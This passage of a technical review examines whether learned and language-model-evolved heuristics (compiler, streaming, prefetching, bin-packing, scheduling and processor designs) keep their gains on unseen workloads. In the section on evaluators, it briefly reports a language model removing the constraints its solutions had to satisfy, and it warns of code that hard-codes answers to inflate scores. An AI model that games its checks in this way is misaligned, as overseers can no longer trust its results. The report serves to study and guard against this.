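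The solver's performance on new graphs therefore depends mainly on whether the reduction rules suit them. When the vertices had weights, the rules still solved some types of random graph immediately but ran out of time on another. A developer who credited the network with the original score would wrongly blame it for such a failure, and might try to fix the problem with more training data.

The same test gave the opposite result for another solver, Learning What to Defer. Replacing its network's output with random values made its solutions noticeably worse. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, so it learned by trial and error instead of copying known solutions. It trained only on SATLIB, yet without reduction or local search it found near-optimal solutions on every other collection except VC-BM. On the DIMACS graphs, it took an average of 4 seconds, compared with 121 for KaMIS.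 This is good evidence of transfer, because the test graphs came from different sources and the random-value test shows that the network was responsible for much of the result.

Replacing predictions with random values is worth doing before the other noise experiments, since it needs no new training and affects how to read their results. If random values leave the score unchanged, training the model with noise is unlikely to improve it, and a stable score under noisy predictions is not evidence of a robust design. In AugServe, even the largest errors, at 50%, left short requests ahead of much longer ones. Running it with completely random predictions would help show whether goodput stayed stable because the scheduler corrects its mistakes or because the predictions matter little.

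## Learned components in deployed systems

Noise injection can only alter the cases a developer already has. After release, users supply the cases, and the component's effect is harder to measure because nobody runs the same job twice under identical conditions, once with the old heuristic and once with the new component.

### A year of compiler updates at AMD

A computer game draws each frame with shaders, small programs that work out the positions of shapes and the colours of pixels. AMD's graphics processors run a shader on items in groups of 32 or 64 at once. Groups of 64 can be faster if there is enough memory bandwidth, while groups of 32 spread memory accesses over time and so strain the memory less. Which size is better depends partly on what other shaders are running at that moment, but the compiler has to set the size without this information.

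In *Generating GPU Compiler Heuristics Using Reinforcement Learning*, Colbert, Daly and Rubin (2021) trained a small neural network to make a compiler decision for each shader. Its input is 44 numbers describing the shader, including how many memory and control-flow instructions it has and how many registers it uses. The input takes up 176 bytes and the network less than 20 KB, which is small enough for the compiler to run the network on every shader.

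Colbert and colleagues trained the network with a reward of F/F₀, where F is the application's frame rate with the network's choices and F₀ is its frame rate with the compiler's defaults. They used the frame rate of the whole application because shaders compete for the same hardware, and speeding up one can slow down another. But a benchmark has about 230 different shaders and only one frame rate. If a game runs at 102 frames per second instead of 100, every shader's choice of width gets a reward of 1.02, whether or not that choice helped. Separating the useful choices from the rest requires repeated runs with different choices.

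The rewards go into a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each set of shader features s and each width a. A new reward r changes the entry to

(1 − α) · ω^Δt · Q(s, a) + α · r

where α sets the speed of learning and Δt is the number of compiler changes since the last measurement. The factor ω^Δt reduces the weight of old measurements, since the compiler that produced them no longer exists. The training then converts each pair of entries into probabilities in proportion to e^(Q/ρ). With entries of 1.02 and 1.00, a ρ of 0.1 gives the better width a probability of 55%, and a ρ of 0.01 gives it 88%. Lowering ρ during training therefore moves the system from trying both widths to settling on one.

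Finally, the network learns to reproduce these probabilities, because the full table would be too large for the compiler and has no entries for new shaders. Colbert and colleagues built each new network into the latest compiler, ran all the benchmarks again and repeated the process 45 times.

The frame rate on AMD's Radeon 6800 XT matched or beat the default on 98% of more than 150 benchmarks, with an average gain of 1.6% and a maximum of 15.8%. The baseline was a driver that AMD's experts had already tuned, and a single shader has limited influence on the frame rate. For example, making a shader that takes 5% of the time 20% faster raises the frame rate by only about 0.8%.

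Colbert and colleagues trained and scored the network on the same suite and report no held-out application. The 1.6% gain was therefore measured on training data, like the 44% gain from Stephenson and colleagues' evolved hyperblock function, and does not show how much a new game would gain.

AMD put the network into its production compiler, and the researchers followed it through a year of compiler updates without retraining it. The updates changed the network's inputs. Over the year, the number of instructions in the compiler's version of a given shader could change by as much as 50%, even though the game's own code stayed the same. But the researchers used the same benchmarks as in training, so they did not test the network on new programs.

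Colbert and colleagues tracked what they call stability, the share of benchmarks without a statistically significant regression. A benchmark counts as a regression if a one-tailed t-test at the 5% level finds it slower with the network than with the default choice. They conclude that the network is resilient to updates, but the measure has weaknesses. At the 5% level, noise alone would flag about seven or eight of 150 benchmarks, so a network with no effect would score about 95%. The test would usually miss a small slowdown on a benchmark with noisy frame rates. Stability also counts only regressions, so it could stay at 100% while the average gain fell to zero.

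Colbert and colleagues doubt that one policy suits all games. They conjecture that the best policy may be closely tied to the set of applications in the suite, and they distinguish this from overfitting. Suppose shaders in two games have the same 44 features, but one runs faster with groups of 32 and the other with groups of 64 because different shaders run alongside them. The network must choose the same group size for both. The better choice then depends on how much weight each game gets, and more training data would not resolve the conflict. If they are right, a distribution shift changes the best policy as well as the average score. Testing this requires a set of held-out games, and they left the question to future work.

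Colbert and colleagues retrained the network for a second processor, the Radeon RX 5700 XT. Retraining started from the first processor's table and network and took only ten rounds. The new version matched or beat the default on 94.4% of 270 benchmarks, with an average gain of 1.5%, and about 15 benchmarks ran slower. They do not report how the original network did on the second processor before retraining, so the experiment shows that the training method carries over to new hardware but not that the policy does.

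### Google's inlining network in use

Trofin and colleagues tested their inlining network on software outside its training set and found gains on other applications and on code from four months later. On the search application they trained on, the three versions of the network reduced code size by 3.74%, 4.95% and 5.94%. The version with the 3.74% reduction took about 20 times as much computing to train as the one with the 4.95% reduction. These two versions had the same structure but used different training algorithms.

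The compiler's network was designed for production use from the beginning. It does not learn while the compiler is in use, because developers need the same source code to produce the same program every time. It also had to work on new code without frequent retraining, since teams would not adopt a compiler that added a training step to each release. The network made compilation about 1% slower and increased the compiler's memory use by 0.65%.

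When the network performs badly on a program, engineers can add that program to the training set and retrain. If the problem delays a release, they can return to the old heuristic for only the affected module. Trofin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had little experience yet with either situation.

In the lecture *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*, Trofin dates the network's first use to about 2020, in Fuchsia, an operating system for Google's Assistant devices. Chrome on Android and part of Google's internal cloud software began using it in 2022. Slides from Google, published by LLVM (2025), list the network as still in production in Chrome on mobile devices, Fuchsia and the Google Search app for Android.

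Five years of use is good evidence that the savings are real, because program size is unusually easy to check. A program is the same size on the developer's machine as on the phones that download it, so Google can compile a release with the old heuristic and again with the network, then compare the two files to find the difference for every user before anyone installs it. Because Google can test each release directly, it hardly matters whether the benchmark resembles real use.

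Long use in products is weaker evidence that one trained network lasts for years. *Delete InlineSizeEstimatorAnalysis* (Grossman, 2025), a proposed change to LLVM, removes code that once estimated how individual inlining decisions affected size, so that the estimates could serve as rewards in training. Grossman explains that the training methods have since changed and that nobody had used the code for a couple of years. The products may therefore have received newly trained networks along the way. According to a guide from Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, developers who train their own network can expect a model to hold up to code changes for weeks or months.

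The published savings also vary with how Google reports them. In slides for a panel discussion, *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues (2022) report savings of up to 20% across Google's projects, more than three times the best reduction on the search application (5.94%). The 20% figure applies only to the most favourable project, so a team considering the network should expect a smaller saving.

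Speed has been harder to improve. Google's other learned policy in LLVM, for register allocation, is trained to minimize the extra loads and stores a program needs when its variables do not all fit in registers. The training reward is based on a count of these instructions rather than the program's running time, because timings are slow to collect and noisy. In a 2022 account of both policies, Trofin and colleagues report that the register allocation policy raised queries per second by 0.3% to 1.5% on a set of large data-centre applications, and that the gain lasted for months after deployment.

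This result is more demanding than the one for size because the policy was trained on one software package with a substitute for speed, and the gain appeared in the actual throughput of other applications. A gain of 0.3% would be useful across a large fleet of servers, but it is small enough that the measurement method matters a great deal, and the account does not include margins of error or the number of applications.

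Google has not had the same success with inlining for speed. According to the 2025 slides, neural networks are difficult to use there because it is hard to model what makes a data-centre application faster. Inlining affects speed in several ways, so counting a single kind of instruction would not capture its effect.

That remark is one of the few signs of difficulty in Google's published record. Companies have little reason to describe a component that they tried and withdrew, or a team that declined to switch. Outsiders can learn from these reports that a learned heuristic can keep its gain in production, but not how often one fails to. The reports also concern a compiler, whose input changes at the pace of software development. A cache or a scheduler can face a different workload within minutes, so months of stable results in a compiler are weak evidence that a learned component would be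 stable in either.

### A randomised trial of video streaming

The most careful live test of a learned component comes from video streaming. A streaming service stores each video in chunks a few seconds long, with several versions of each chunk at different levels of compression. An algorithm chooses which version of each chunk to send. Larger versions look better but take longer to download, and the video stalls if the viewer finishes the downloaded chunks before the next one arrives.

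Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, set up Puffer, a free website that streams live American television, and used it to compare five such algorithms. The site randomly assigned each session to one of them and did not tell viewers which. Connections differ greatly, and random assignment gives every algorithm a similar mix of fast and slow ones, apart from chance differences that statistics can estimate. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019, and the analysis covers 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of viewing.

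Two of the algorithms used neural networks. Pensieve, from 2017, was trained by trial and error in a simulator that replayed recorded network speeds, and its neural network chooses the version directly. Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed, uses a neural network only to predict how long each version would take to send. BBA, the simple rule in the comparison, allows larger chunks when the viewer has more video in reserve.

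| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Plans ahead using a network trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC-HM | Plans ahead using an average of recent speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| BBA | Simple rule based on the reserve | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | Network trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
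| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

Picture quality here is a standard measure of similarity to the original picture, and higher is better. Pensieve's original paper reported gains of 12–25% over earlier methods, including BBA, a simple rule. On Puffer, Pensieve had lower picture quality than BBA. Its stall time was about a tenth lower, but that difference is within the margin of error. MPC-HM, a planner with no learned parts, also failed to beat BBA overall. Only Fugu consistently did better than BBA on both stalls and quality.

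Even with at least two and a half years of viewing for each algorithm, the 95% margin of error on stall time was between 13% and 21% of the measured value. Only 4% of streams stalled, so a few bad connections have a large effect on total stall time. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of viewing to reliably tell apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. Earlier papers had claimed gains of that size from live tests lasting hours or days, which were too short to detect them.

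A test at Facebook gave a result similar to Puffer's. An earlier draft of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) reports that Pensieve's developers tried an algorithm similar to Pensieve on the company's video traffic. It raised the average bitrate, the amount of data per second of video, by 1.6%. Over 30 million streams, the test found no statistically significant change in stall time.

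### Training on live data

Fugu's network learns from what happened on Puffer. Each time the site sends a chunk, it records the chunk's size, the state of the connection and the time the chunk took to arrive. The network uses these records to predict the sending time of future chunks. An ordinary planning algorithm then looks five chunks ahead and picks the sequence of versions with the highest total score, where each chunk scores

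quality − |change in quality| − 100 × seconds stalled

The network gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of sending time rather than a single estimate. Suppose the viewer has 4 seconds of video in reserve, and a large version of the next chunk has a 90% chance of taking 2 seconds and a 10% chance of taking 6. A planner that used only the most likely time would predict no stall and send the large version for slightly better quality. With the full probabilities, it calculates an average stall of 0.2 seconds, which carries a penalty of 20 points, far more than the one or two decibels it could gain. On the live site, viewers had about five times as much stalling when Yan and colleagues ran a version of Fugu that used only the most likely time. Replacing the neural network with linear regression led to about two and a half times as much stalling.

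The researchers trained another copy of Fugu in an emulator to find out how much the source of the training data mattered. The emulator ran the real streaming software over an artificial connection, replaying speeds that the US Federal Communications Commission had recorded on home broadband lines, as Pensieve's developers had done in their tests. The researchers then ran this copy on the live site alongside the other algorithms between January and April 2019. It performed worse than every other algorithm, including the simple rule, and the researchers called its performance "horrible". It had the same design as the successful version, so the difference came from the training data.

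The emulator results would also have led to the wrong choice of algorithm. Pensieve stalled the least and MPC-HM had the best picture quality in the emulator, but in the live trial RobustMPC-HM stalled the least and Fugu had the best picture quality.

Part of the explanation is that the recorded speeds had a markedly different distribution from those on Puffer. In early 2020, Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on speeds sampled from Puffer sessions. Over 3.8 years of viewing, split among four algorithms, the retrained version did better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu, which suggests that the difference in speeds explains only part of the gap.

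A recording of past speeds doesn't show how the connection would have responded to a different choice. A larger chunk can travel at a different speed from a small one, and delays and competing traffic vary from moment to moment. Fugu can avoid much of this problem because it predicts sending times, which requires only a record of what was sent and when it arrived. Pensieve learns from the consequences of its own decisions, so training it requires either a faithful simulator or a very large number of live viewers. This gives developers a reason to limit the learned part to a prediction that the system can check soon afterwards, and to leave the decision to an ordinary algorithm.

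Some of Pensieve's disadvantage may come from the measure. Pensieve aims for a high bitrate, while the other four received the picture quality of each version and tried to maximise that. Yan and colleagues note that Pensieve might do better if it had the same information. However, even on bitrate, Pensieve was behind BBA.

The age of the training data mattered less than where it came from. The site retrained Fugu's neural network every day on the previous two weeks of viewing. In a further randomised comparison, with 10.7 years of viewing, this daily version did no better than versions up to 11 months old. This result and the months of stable gains at Google suggest that a component suited to its environment can keep working for a long time, at least while the environment changes slowly. Yan and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar type of network connection could still cause a sudden failure.

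A live trial like this one measures what matters to users, but only at one site. Puffer streamed a handful of television channels from a single university server to viewers across the United States. A commercial service usually stores copies of its videos close to its viewers, so the network paths are shorter and may behave differently. Yan and colleagues don't know whether their trained neural network would work from another location, or whether retraining it there would be enough. They also both designed Fugu and ran the trial, although they published the data and opened Puffer to other researchers' algorithms.

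### Recorded workloads from data centres

Processor designers cannot run a trial like Puffer's, because the decisions are built into circuits that cannot be changed once the chip is made. They instead test new designs in simulators that replay recordings of real programs. In the doctoral dissertation *Mitigating the Memory Bottleneck with Machine Learning-Driven and Data-Aware Microarchitectural Techniques*, Bera (2026) used this method to check whether learned policies work on programs that were not used to design them.

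The main example is Pythia, a prefetcher that Bera and colleagues introduced in 2021. It monitors a program's memory accesses, chooses which data to fetch in advance, and receives a reward based on the result, including the effect on the rest of the memory system. Unlike the networks at AMD and Google, Pythia keeps learning while each program runs, so it has no fixed set of training programs. But its designers chose its inputs, rewards and learning rate using a particular set of workloads, and these choices could suit those workloads better than others.

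Bera tested Pythia on 483 recordings from the 4th Data Prefetching Championship, a competition for prefetcher designs that he helped to organise. Of these, 359 came from Google's data centres, 81 from AI models such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion, and 43 from programs that search for patterns in graphs. The collection did not exist when Bera and his colleagues designed Pythia, and he did not change Pythia's settings for the test.

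| Prefetcher | Average gain over no prefetching, one core | Average gain over no prefetching, four cores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| MLOP | 14.2% | 10.8% |
| Bingo | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| SPP | 9.1% | 7.2% |

The other three are hand-designed prefetchers. For the four-core test, Bera combined the recordings into 966 groups of four programs running at once. Pythia came first in both tests, so its advantage extended beyond the workloads its designers had used.

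The averages don't show a large difference between kinds of program. With one core, Pythia beat MLOP by 3.9% and Bingo by 6.3% on the Google recordings, but trailed them by 14.2% and 11.2% on the AI recordings. With four cores, the gaps on the AI recordings were 16.2% and 20.7%. Bera attributes these gaps to AI programs reading memory mostly in long, regular sequences. MLOP and Bingo suit such sequences because they fetch many items ahead at a time, while Pythia has no built-in preference for these sequences. Continuous learning did not close the gap, presumably because Pythia can only choose among the actions its designers gave it.

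Pythia's narrow lead with one core therefore depends on the mix of recordings in the collection, 74% of which are Google's. If the three kinds of program had counted equally, MLOP would probably have come first. A processor maker whose customers mainly run AI models would do better with MLOP or Bingo, and can see this only because Bera published separate results for each kind of program.

Replaying recordings is less of a problem for prefetching than for video streaming. Prefetching changes when data arrives but not what the program computes, so a program would usually request the same data in the same order with any prefetcher, and the simulator only has to get the timing right. But the recordings cover a fixed set of programs at one point in time, and the evidence that Pythia suits data-centre software comes from a single company's data centres.

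Bera also reports that two other learned policies kept their gains on the same recordings. Hermes predicts which memory requests will miss every cache on the chip, and starts fetching their data from main memory without waiting for the cache lookups. Athena learns when to use Hermes and when to use the prefetcher, since the two can interfere with each other. Pythia, Hermes and Athena all come from the same research group, which also helped collect the recordings. The competition provides some outside evidence for Pythia, which was one of its baselines. According to Bera, competing teams confirmed that Pythia performed better than any other prefetcher known at the time.

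## Heuristics written by language models: results on unseen workloads

Magellan, which evolved an inlining heuristic for LLVM, is one of many systems in which language models write heuristics as code. Researchers have also tested such heuristics on cloud scheduling, bin packing, flow-shop scheduling and processor design. Some kept or widened their lead on new cases, but one bin-packing heuristic used more than twice as many bins as necessary.

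### How the loop works

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, call the approach AI-Driven Research for Systems and describe a loop with five parts:

1. A prompt generator writes the request to the language model. It contains the problem, the relevant code and some earlier solutions.
2. A solution generator sends the request to one or more models, which write a new heuristic or edit an old one.
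3. An evaluator runs the code on a fixed set of workloads and returns a score, often with error messages or results for individual workloads.
4. A store keeps the solutions with their scores and feedback.
5. A selector chooses some of the stored solutions as parents, and the prompt generator puts them into the next request.

People still write the problem description, the evaluator and the starting program. In ten case studies from networking, databases and other areas, the loop ran for at most eight hours and cost at most $30 per problem. The researchers spent between a few hours and a few days preparing it.

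A search that always chose the highest-scoring candidate as the parent would soon produce only variations on one idea. To avoid this, OpenEvolve, an open-source framework, keeps several separate populations and sometimes picks a parent at random. Another framework, GEPA, compares candidates on each workload separately. If one policy is best on the first workload and another is best on the second, GEPA keeps both as possible parents, even if a third has a higher average.

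In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that searches for heuristics without keeping a population of them. It shows the model its recent attempts, a summary of older ones and the best heuristic so far, then prompts it for the next one. They tested this memory on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 50 cities, a small model and the full memory, the tours were 10.0% longer than the reference solutions. They were 13.2% longer without the summary and 14.6% longer without the best heuristic so far.

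### Renting cheap machines before a deadline

One of the Berkeley case studies is about scheduling jobs on spot instances, which are spare machines that cloud companies rent out for 60–90% less than the on-demand price but can take back at any time. When a machine is taken back, the job loses time while a new one is set up. The scheduler has to finish each job by its deadline at the lowest cost.

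The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares a job's progress with a steady pace. A job that needs 10 hours of computing and has 20 hours to finish should have done 4 hours of work after 8 hours. If it has done less, the policy runs it immediately, on a spot instance if one is available and on an on-demand machine otherwise. If the job is on schedule, the policy generally uses a spot instance if one is available and otherwise waits. Its weakness is that it uses spot instances even when they are likely to be brief, so a job can repeat its setup many times and make little progress.

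Cheng and colleagues started the loop from a simpler policy and ran GEPA with Gemini 3 for 100 rounds. The resulting policy records how long past periods of spot availability lasted and calculates the slack, the time left minus the time the job still needs. When slack runs low, it moves the job to an on-demand machine and keeps it there until spot instances have been available for at least as long as in a typical past period. When there is plenty of slack, it can wait for better conditions.

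The evolved policy improved on Uniform Progress by 6% on average and by up to 35% on individual traces, which are recordings of when spot instances were available. A summary table in the same paper gives 7% and 16%, apparently from an earlier experiment.

The gain also depended on the search framework. Cheng and colleagues ran three frameworks with two language models each, three times per combination. The published policy, Uniform Progress, had a cost score of 101.68 (lower is better). Policies found with GEPA averaged 95.69 using Gemini 3 and 99.13 using GPT-5, but those from the other four combinations averaged between 105.0 and 112.7. The 6% gain therefore came from the best of six combinations, and a team that tried only one might have found no improvement.

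The result also comes from an easy test. The search used a sample of 30% of the traces for each configuration, and the final score covers the full set, which appears to include that sample. The remaining traces are new to the search but come from the same collection.

### Advice on overfitting and evaluators

Cheng and colleagues also repeated the spot-instance search with only one availability pattern in the evaluator. The resulting policies did worse on unseen workloads, and more varied traces reduced the problem. They recommend broad test sets that include unusual cases, a separate validation set, and a penalty on program length to discourage code that hard-codes answers for particular workloads.

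The amount of feedback also mattered. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the evaluator returned only the total cost, by 13.0% when it returned details of the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% when it returned a full breakdown for every trace. In theory, less feedback leaves less room for score inflation, but it also gives the search less information about what to fix, and here the least feedback gave the worst result. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. A long, detailed prompt might also distract the model. Comparing scores on the feedback traces with scores on new traces would help separate the two explanations.

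Noise in the evaluator causes a different problem. In a network simulation with slightly random start times, the same code could get different scores on different runs. GEPA, which first requires each candidate to outscore its parent on a small sample, rejected 89–97% of proposals in this setting. Cheng and colleagues suggest running each candidate several times and using the median score.

They also advise limiting which parts of a program the model may edit, because when it could rewrite a whole file, it sometimes removed the constraints its solutions were supposed to satisfy. *Let the Barbarians In*, the team's shorter account for SIGOPS, an association of systems researchers, calls a flawed evaluator the primary cause of flawed solutions.

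Most of these evaluators are simulators, because a loop that tests hundreds of candidates has to evaluate each one quickly. Cheng and colleagues propose testing in stages, from a rough cost model through more detailed simulators to the real system. The last stage is important because it can change which candidate does best. In the Puffer trial of video streaming, the algorithms that did best in the emulator were different from those that did best with real viewers.

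A language model may have been trained on a good solution to a workload that is new to the search loop, a complication that earlier kinds of search did not have. In a study of transaction scheduling, which orders database operations to reduce conflicts, OpenEvolve started from a random scheduler and arrived at the best published algorithm. Cheng and colleagues think the model had probably been trained on the paper describing it. A high score in such a case is weak evidence of how the loop would do on a problem nobody has solved. The loop also beat the existing algorithm by a wide margin on a version of the problem with no published solution, which is better evidence that it can find something new.

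### Bin packing beyond the training distribution

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must place each in a bin before it sees the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The classic first-fit rule uses the first open bin with enough room, while best fit uses the fullest bin with enough room. If two bins have 30 and 45 units of space left and an item of size 28 arrives, best fit puts it in the bin with 30.

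Two frameworks, FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), had each evolved functions that score the available bins, and each item goes into the bin with the highest score. Some training instances had item sizes spread evenly over a range, and others had sizes that followed a Weibull distribution, which researchers consider closer to many real scheduling problems.

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five of these evolved heuristics with five hand-designed ones. They first confirmed that the evolved heuristics did well on new instances from their own distribution. For the instances with the most items, the table shows how many more bins each heuristic used than a simple lower bound, the total item size divided by the bin capacity.

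| Heuristic | Item sizes | Excess bins | Excess bins for best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS1 (FunSearch) | Even | 2.47% | 4.94% |
| FS2 (FunSearch) | Even | 3.84% | 4.94% |
| FSW (FunSearch) | Weibull | 0.37% | 4.00% |
| EoH | Weibull | 0.56% | 4.00% |

Sim and colleagues then ran all ten heuristics on 6,064 instances from 12 public data sets. Best fit came first, with an average excess of 5.85%. FS1 came second, and EoC, a version of EoH that evolves code without written descriptions, came fourth. FSW, the best performer in the first test, came last with an average excess of 113%. They rank FS2 eighth in their results but EoH eighth in their conclusion, so it is unclear which did worse.

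EoH had beaten EoC in the original Weibull tests, but EoC did better across the 12 data sets and was the best of all ten heuristics on a Weibull data set with different parameters. A training score therefore does not always show even which of two evolved heuristics is better. By contrast, Google's three inlining networks had ranked in the same order on most new software.

The code may explain why FS1 did so much better than FSW on new data. FS1 gives high scores to bins where the item would leave a gap of only a few units, and the same score to every bin with a gap of more than about 20. In a data set where bins hold 100,000 units, nearly all gaps are larger than that, so nearly all bins tie. If the program takes the first of the tied bins, as seems likely, FS1 turns into first fit, a rule that works reasonably well on almost anything. FSW combines powers of the free space and the item size,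 then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it. This formula has no built-in fallback to a sensible rule when the sizes differ from those it was tuned on.

Sim and colleagues tested whether the constants caused the poor results by retuning them with a standard tool. For the four heuristics where the tool found new values, the average excess over the 12 data sets changed by at most 2.5%. Five instances were too few to retune FS1 reliably. Although they had the same distribution of sizes as its training data, the new constants raised its excess on the largest instances of that kind from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than best fit.

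The ranking depends on how the study combines its results. It adds up the average excess for each data set, so a data set with 10 instances counts as much as one with 3,840. Another measure is the share of instances on which a heuristic matched the best result among the ten heuristics. By that measure, best fit still led with a median of 92% per data set, but EoC was second with 50%, ahead of first fit's 18%.

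Sim and colleagues also used an evolutionary search to create instances that only one of the ten heuristics wins. They found 100 for each heuristic except one, for which they found none. The item sizes came from a uniform distribution like the one used to train FS1 and FS2. FS2 was the best generalist on these instances. When it did not win, it came within 1% of the winner 28% of the time, compared with 12% for best fit. On the public data sets, the same figures were 27% for FS2 and 40% for best fit. Both tests used instances from outside the original search, but only the public data sets changed the distribution of item sizes.

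### Stronger models and unfamiliar schedules

A better language model might be expected to write heuristics that work more widely. Zhu and colleagues tested ten models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, in SimpleEvol and three older frameworks. Each search could try up to 820 heuristics, and they ran every combination three times. They gave each language model a score based on four general benchmarks, and measured the performance of its heuristics as

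P = 1 / (gap + ε)

where the gap is the relative distance from the reference solution and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They then fitted a straight line to show how P changed with the model's score.

One of the problems was flow-shop scheduling, where every job passes through the same machines in the same order. The task is to find the sequence of jobs that finishes soonest. The evolved code guides a local search by changing how the search scores schedules and choosing which jobs to move. The training instances were synthetic.

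On 64 new instances from the same generator, stronger models generally produced better heuristics in all four frameworks. On the Taillard set, a standard public collection with different numbers of jobs and machines, heuristics from stronger models tended to do somewhat worse in all four. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at exploiting regularities in the synthetic instances, some of which do not occur in the Taillard set.

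This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a negative trend is limited. Each line is based on only ten models, whose results vary considerably. The formula for P also gives great weight to small gaps, so a few very good results can change the slope. Reducing a gap from 2% to 1% raises P by about 50, while reducing it from 10% to 9% raises P by about 1.1. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the calculation for their two routing problems, leaving out one model at a time, the order of the frameworks stayed the same.

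The choice of framework transferred better than the choice of model. SimpleEvol gave the best results on the Taillard set with eight of the ten models. It also did best on TSPLIB, a public collection of travelling salesman problems. Its tours there averaged 10.3% longer than the reference solutions, compared with 11.3% for ReEvo, 11.4% for EoH and 21.6% for FunSearch. The TSPLIB comparison covers 15 instances and heuristics written by one small model, GPT-4.1-nano.

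For the routing problems, most of the new test instances differed from the training instances only in size, and stronger models produced better heuristics for them. A developer who tested only on larger instances of the same kind could therefore conclude that a stronger model is always worth paying for, and miss the opposite result when the kind of instance changed.

### Processor designs on held-out traces

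*Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to design parts of a processor. Claude Opus 5 wrote each candidate, a hardware model rejected those that needed too much area or power, and a simulator ran the rest on recorded programs. Each search evaluated 100 candidates.

For prefetching and cache replacement, the search used 58 traces, and the researchers kept another 155 for testing. On the held-out traces, the evolved prefetchers remained the best at both cache levels the researchers tested, and their lead over the strongest earlier designs was wider than on the training traces. Over all 213 traces, programs ran 4.9% faster with the evolved first-level prefetcher than with the best published one. At the second level, the gain was 2.6%.

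Two further changes did not remove the advantage. The search had simulated only one processor core, but the first-level prefetcher's lead grew to 6.7% when four cores shared the memory. When the researchers moved this prefetcher to the second-level cache, where the search had never tested it, it ranked third among the designs there.

Even so, many of the held-out traces are not fully independent. The collection contains 45 traces from Google's data centres and 168 others, which come from only 45 programs. The researchers split the collection by trace rather than by program, so a program can have one recording in the training set and another in the test set. A random split of the Join Order Benchmark creates the same problem, because queries from one template can fall on both sides. The Google traces are a stricter test, because the search used none of them. On these traces, the evolved second-level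 prefetcher was 3.2% faster than the best published design, a slightly larger lead than on the whole collection.

The ranking of cache replacement designs changed on the held-out traces. Kypriotis and colleagues evolved EVO-MJ from Mockingjay, an advanced policy that predicts when a program will next use each item, and EVO-LRU from the simple rule of evicting the item that has gone unused the longest. The table gives the average speed on one core relative to that simple rule.

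| Design | 58 training traces | 155 held-out traces |
|---|---|---|
| EVO-MJ | 1.060 | 1.024 |
| Mockingjay | 1.059 | 1.017 |
| EVO-LRU | 1.049 | 1.040 |

A developer who chose by training score would have picked EVO-MJ, although EVO-LRU did best on the held-out traces. This is mainly because of the Google traces, where Mockingjay ran 9.5% slower than the simple rule and EVO-LRU only 1.3% slower. EVO-MJ has the same weakness because it kept most of Mockingjay's mechanism. Without the Google traces, Mockingjay would have been slightly ahead of EVO-LRU, at 1.064 to 1.057. The better choice therefore depends on how much of the user's software resembles Google's.

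Human direction also partly shaped the broader design. Early searches that started from the simple rule kept arriving at Mockingjay's method of ranking items, so the researchers told the model not to use it. The loop developed a different method only after that instruction. This method estimates how much waiting time the processor would save by keeping each item.

The third task was branch prediction, where a processor guesses which way the program will go at each branch. Here the search aimed for the most work per watt. The evolved predictor was 0.12% faster than a published predictor of similar size on the 64 training traces, but 0.7% slower on 127 held-out ones. The search kept the best of 100 candidates, so a lead as small as 0.12% could easily come from fitting the training traces. Over all the traces, the evolved predictor was 0.43% slower than the published one but needed 15.5% less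 area and slightly less power.

A difference in simulation length can be as misleading as a difference in programs. To save time, the search simulated 200 million instructions of each trace, while the final tests simulated a billion. On one SPEC program, the choice of replacement policy mattered in the short simulation but not in the long one. The researchers left this program out so that the search would not optimise for that short-run effect.

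### One context or many

Researchers disagree about what to do when an evolved heuristic fails on new workloads. Some argue that it should not have to work there. For example, PolicySmith is a framework that uses language models to write policies for caches and networks, and its developers propose generating a policy for each setting and a new one when the setting changes. Others look for heuristics that work widely, either by training on varied cases or by evolving several heuristics that complement each other, as in EoH-S, an extension of EoH.

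On the kind of bin-packing instance it was specialised for, FSW cut the excess from 4.00% to 0.37%, and no general rule in the study came close. Specialised heuristics have also become cheaper to generate. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800–1,400 for one FunSearch experiment and argue that a narrow gain has to justify that cost. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, 120 searches on the travelling salesman problem cost about $1,272, or roughly $11 each. At that price, the cost of the language model is no longer a strong objection to making a new heuristic for each setting.

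A stronger objection is that a specialised heuristic can do great harm when the setting changes before anyone replaces it. For every 100 bins in the lower bound, FSW uses 3.63 fewer than best fit on the kind of instance it specialises in, but 107 more across the 12 public data sets. If all instances need about the same number of bins, the losses outweigh the savings once more than about 3% of instances are of other kinds. An operator who uses FSW therefore needs a reliable way to notice unfamiliar items, and must switch to another rule while the loop searches for a replacement.

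Specialising harms some heuristics much more than others. FS1 is also specialised, and its excess is half that of best fit on its own distribution, but it still came second on the public data sets. Specialising does much less harm when the heuristic acts as a sound general rule on unfamiliar cases. A developer could look for this property in the code or test for it by running candidates on a few very different data sets, even if those data sets don't count towards the training score.

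How often a heuristic needs replacing depends on how quickly the setting changes. Daily retraining did not help in the Puffer trial, and regenerating a heuristic for each small change would help little in a similar setting. Each new version would also need testing, which can take more resources than the search if the test has to run on live users.

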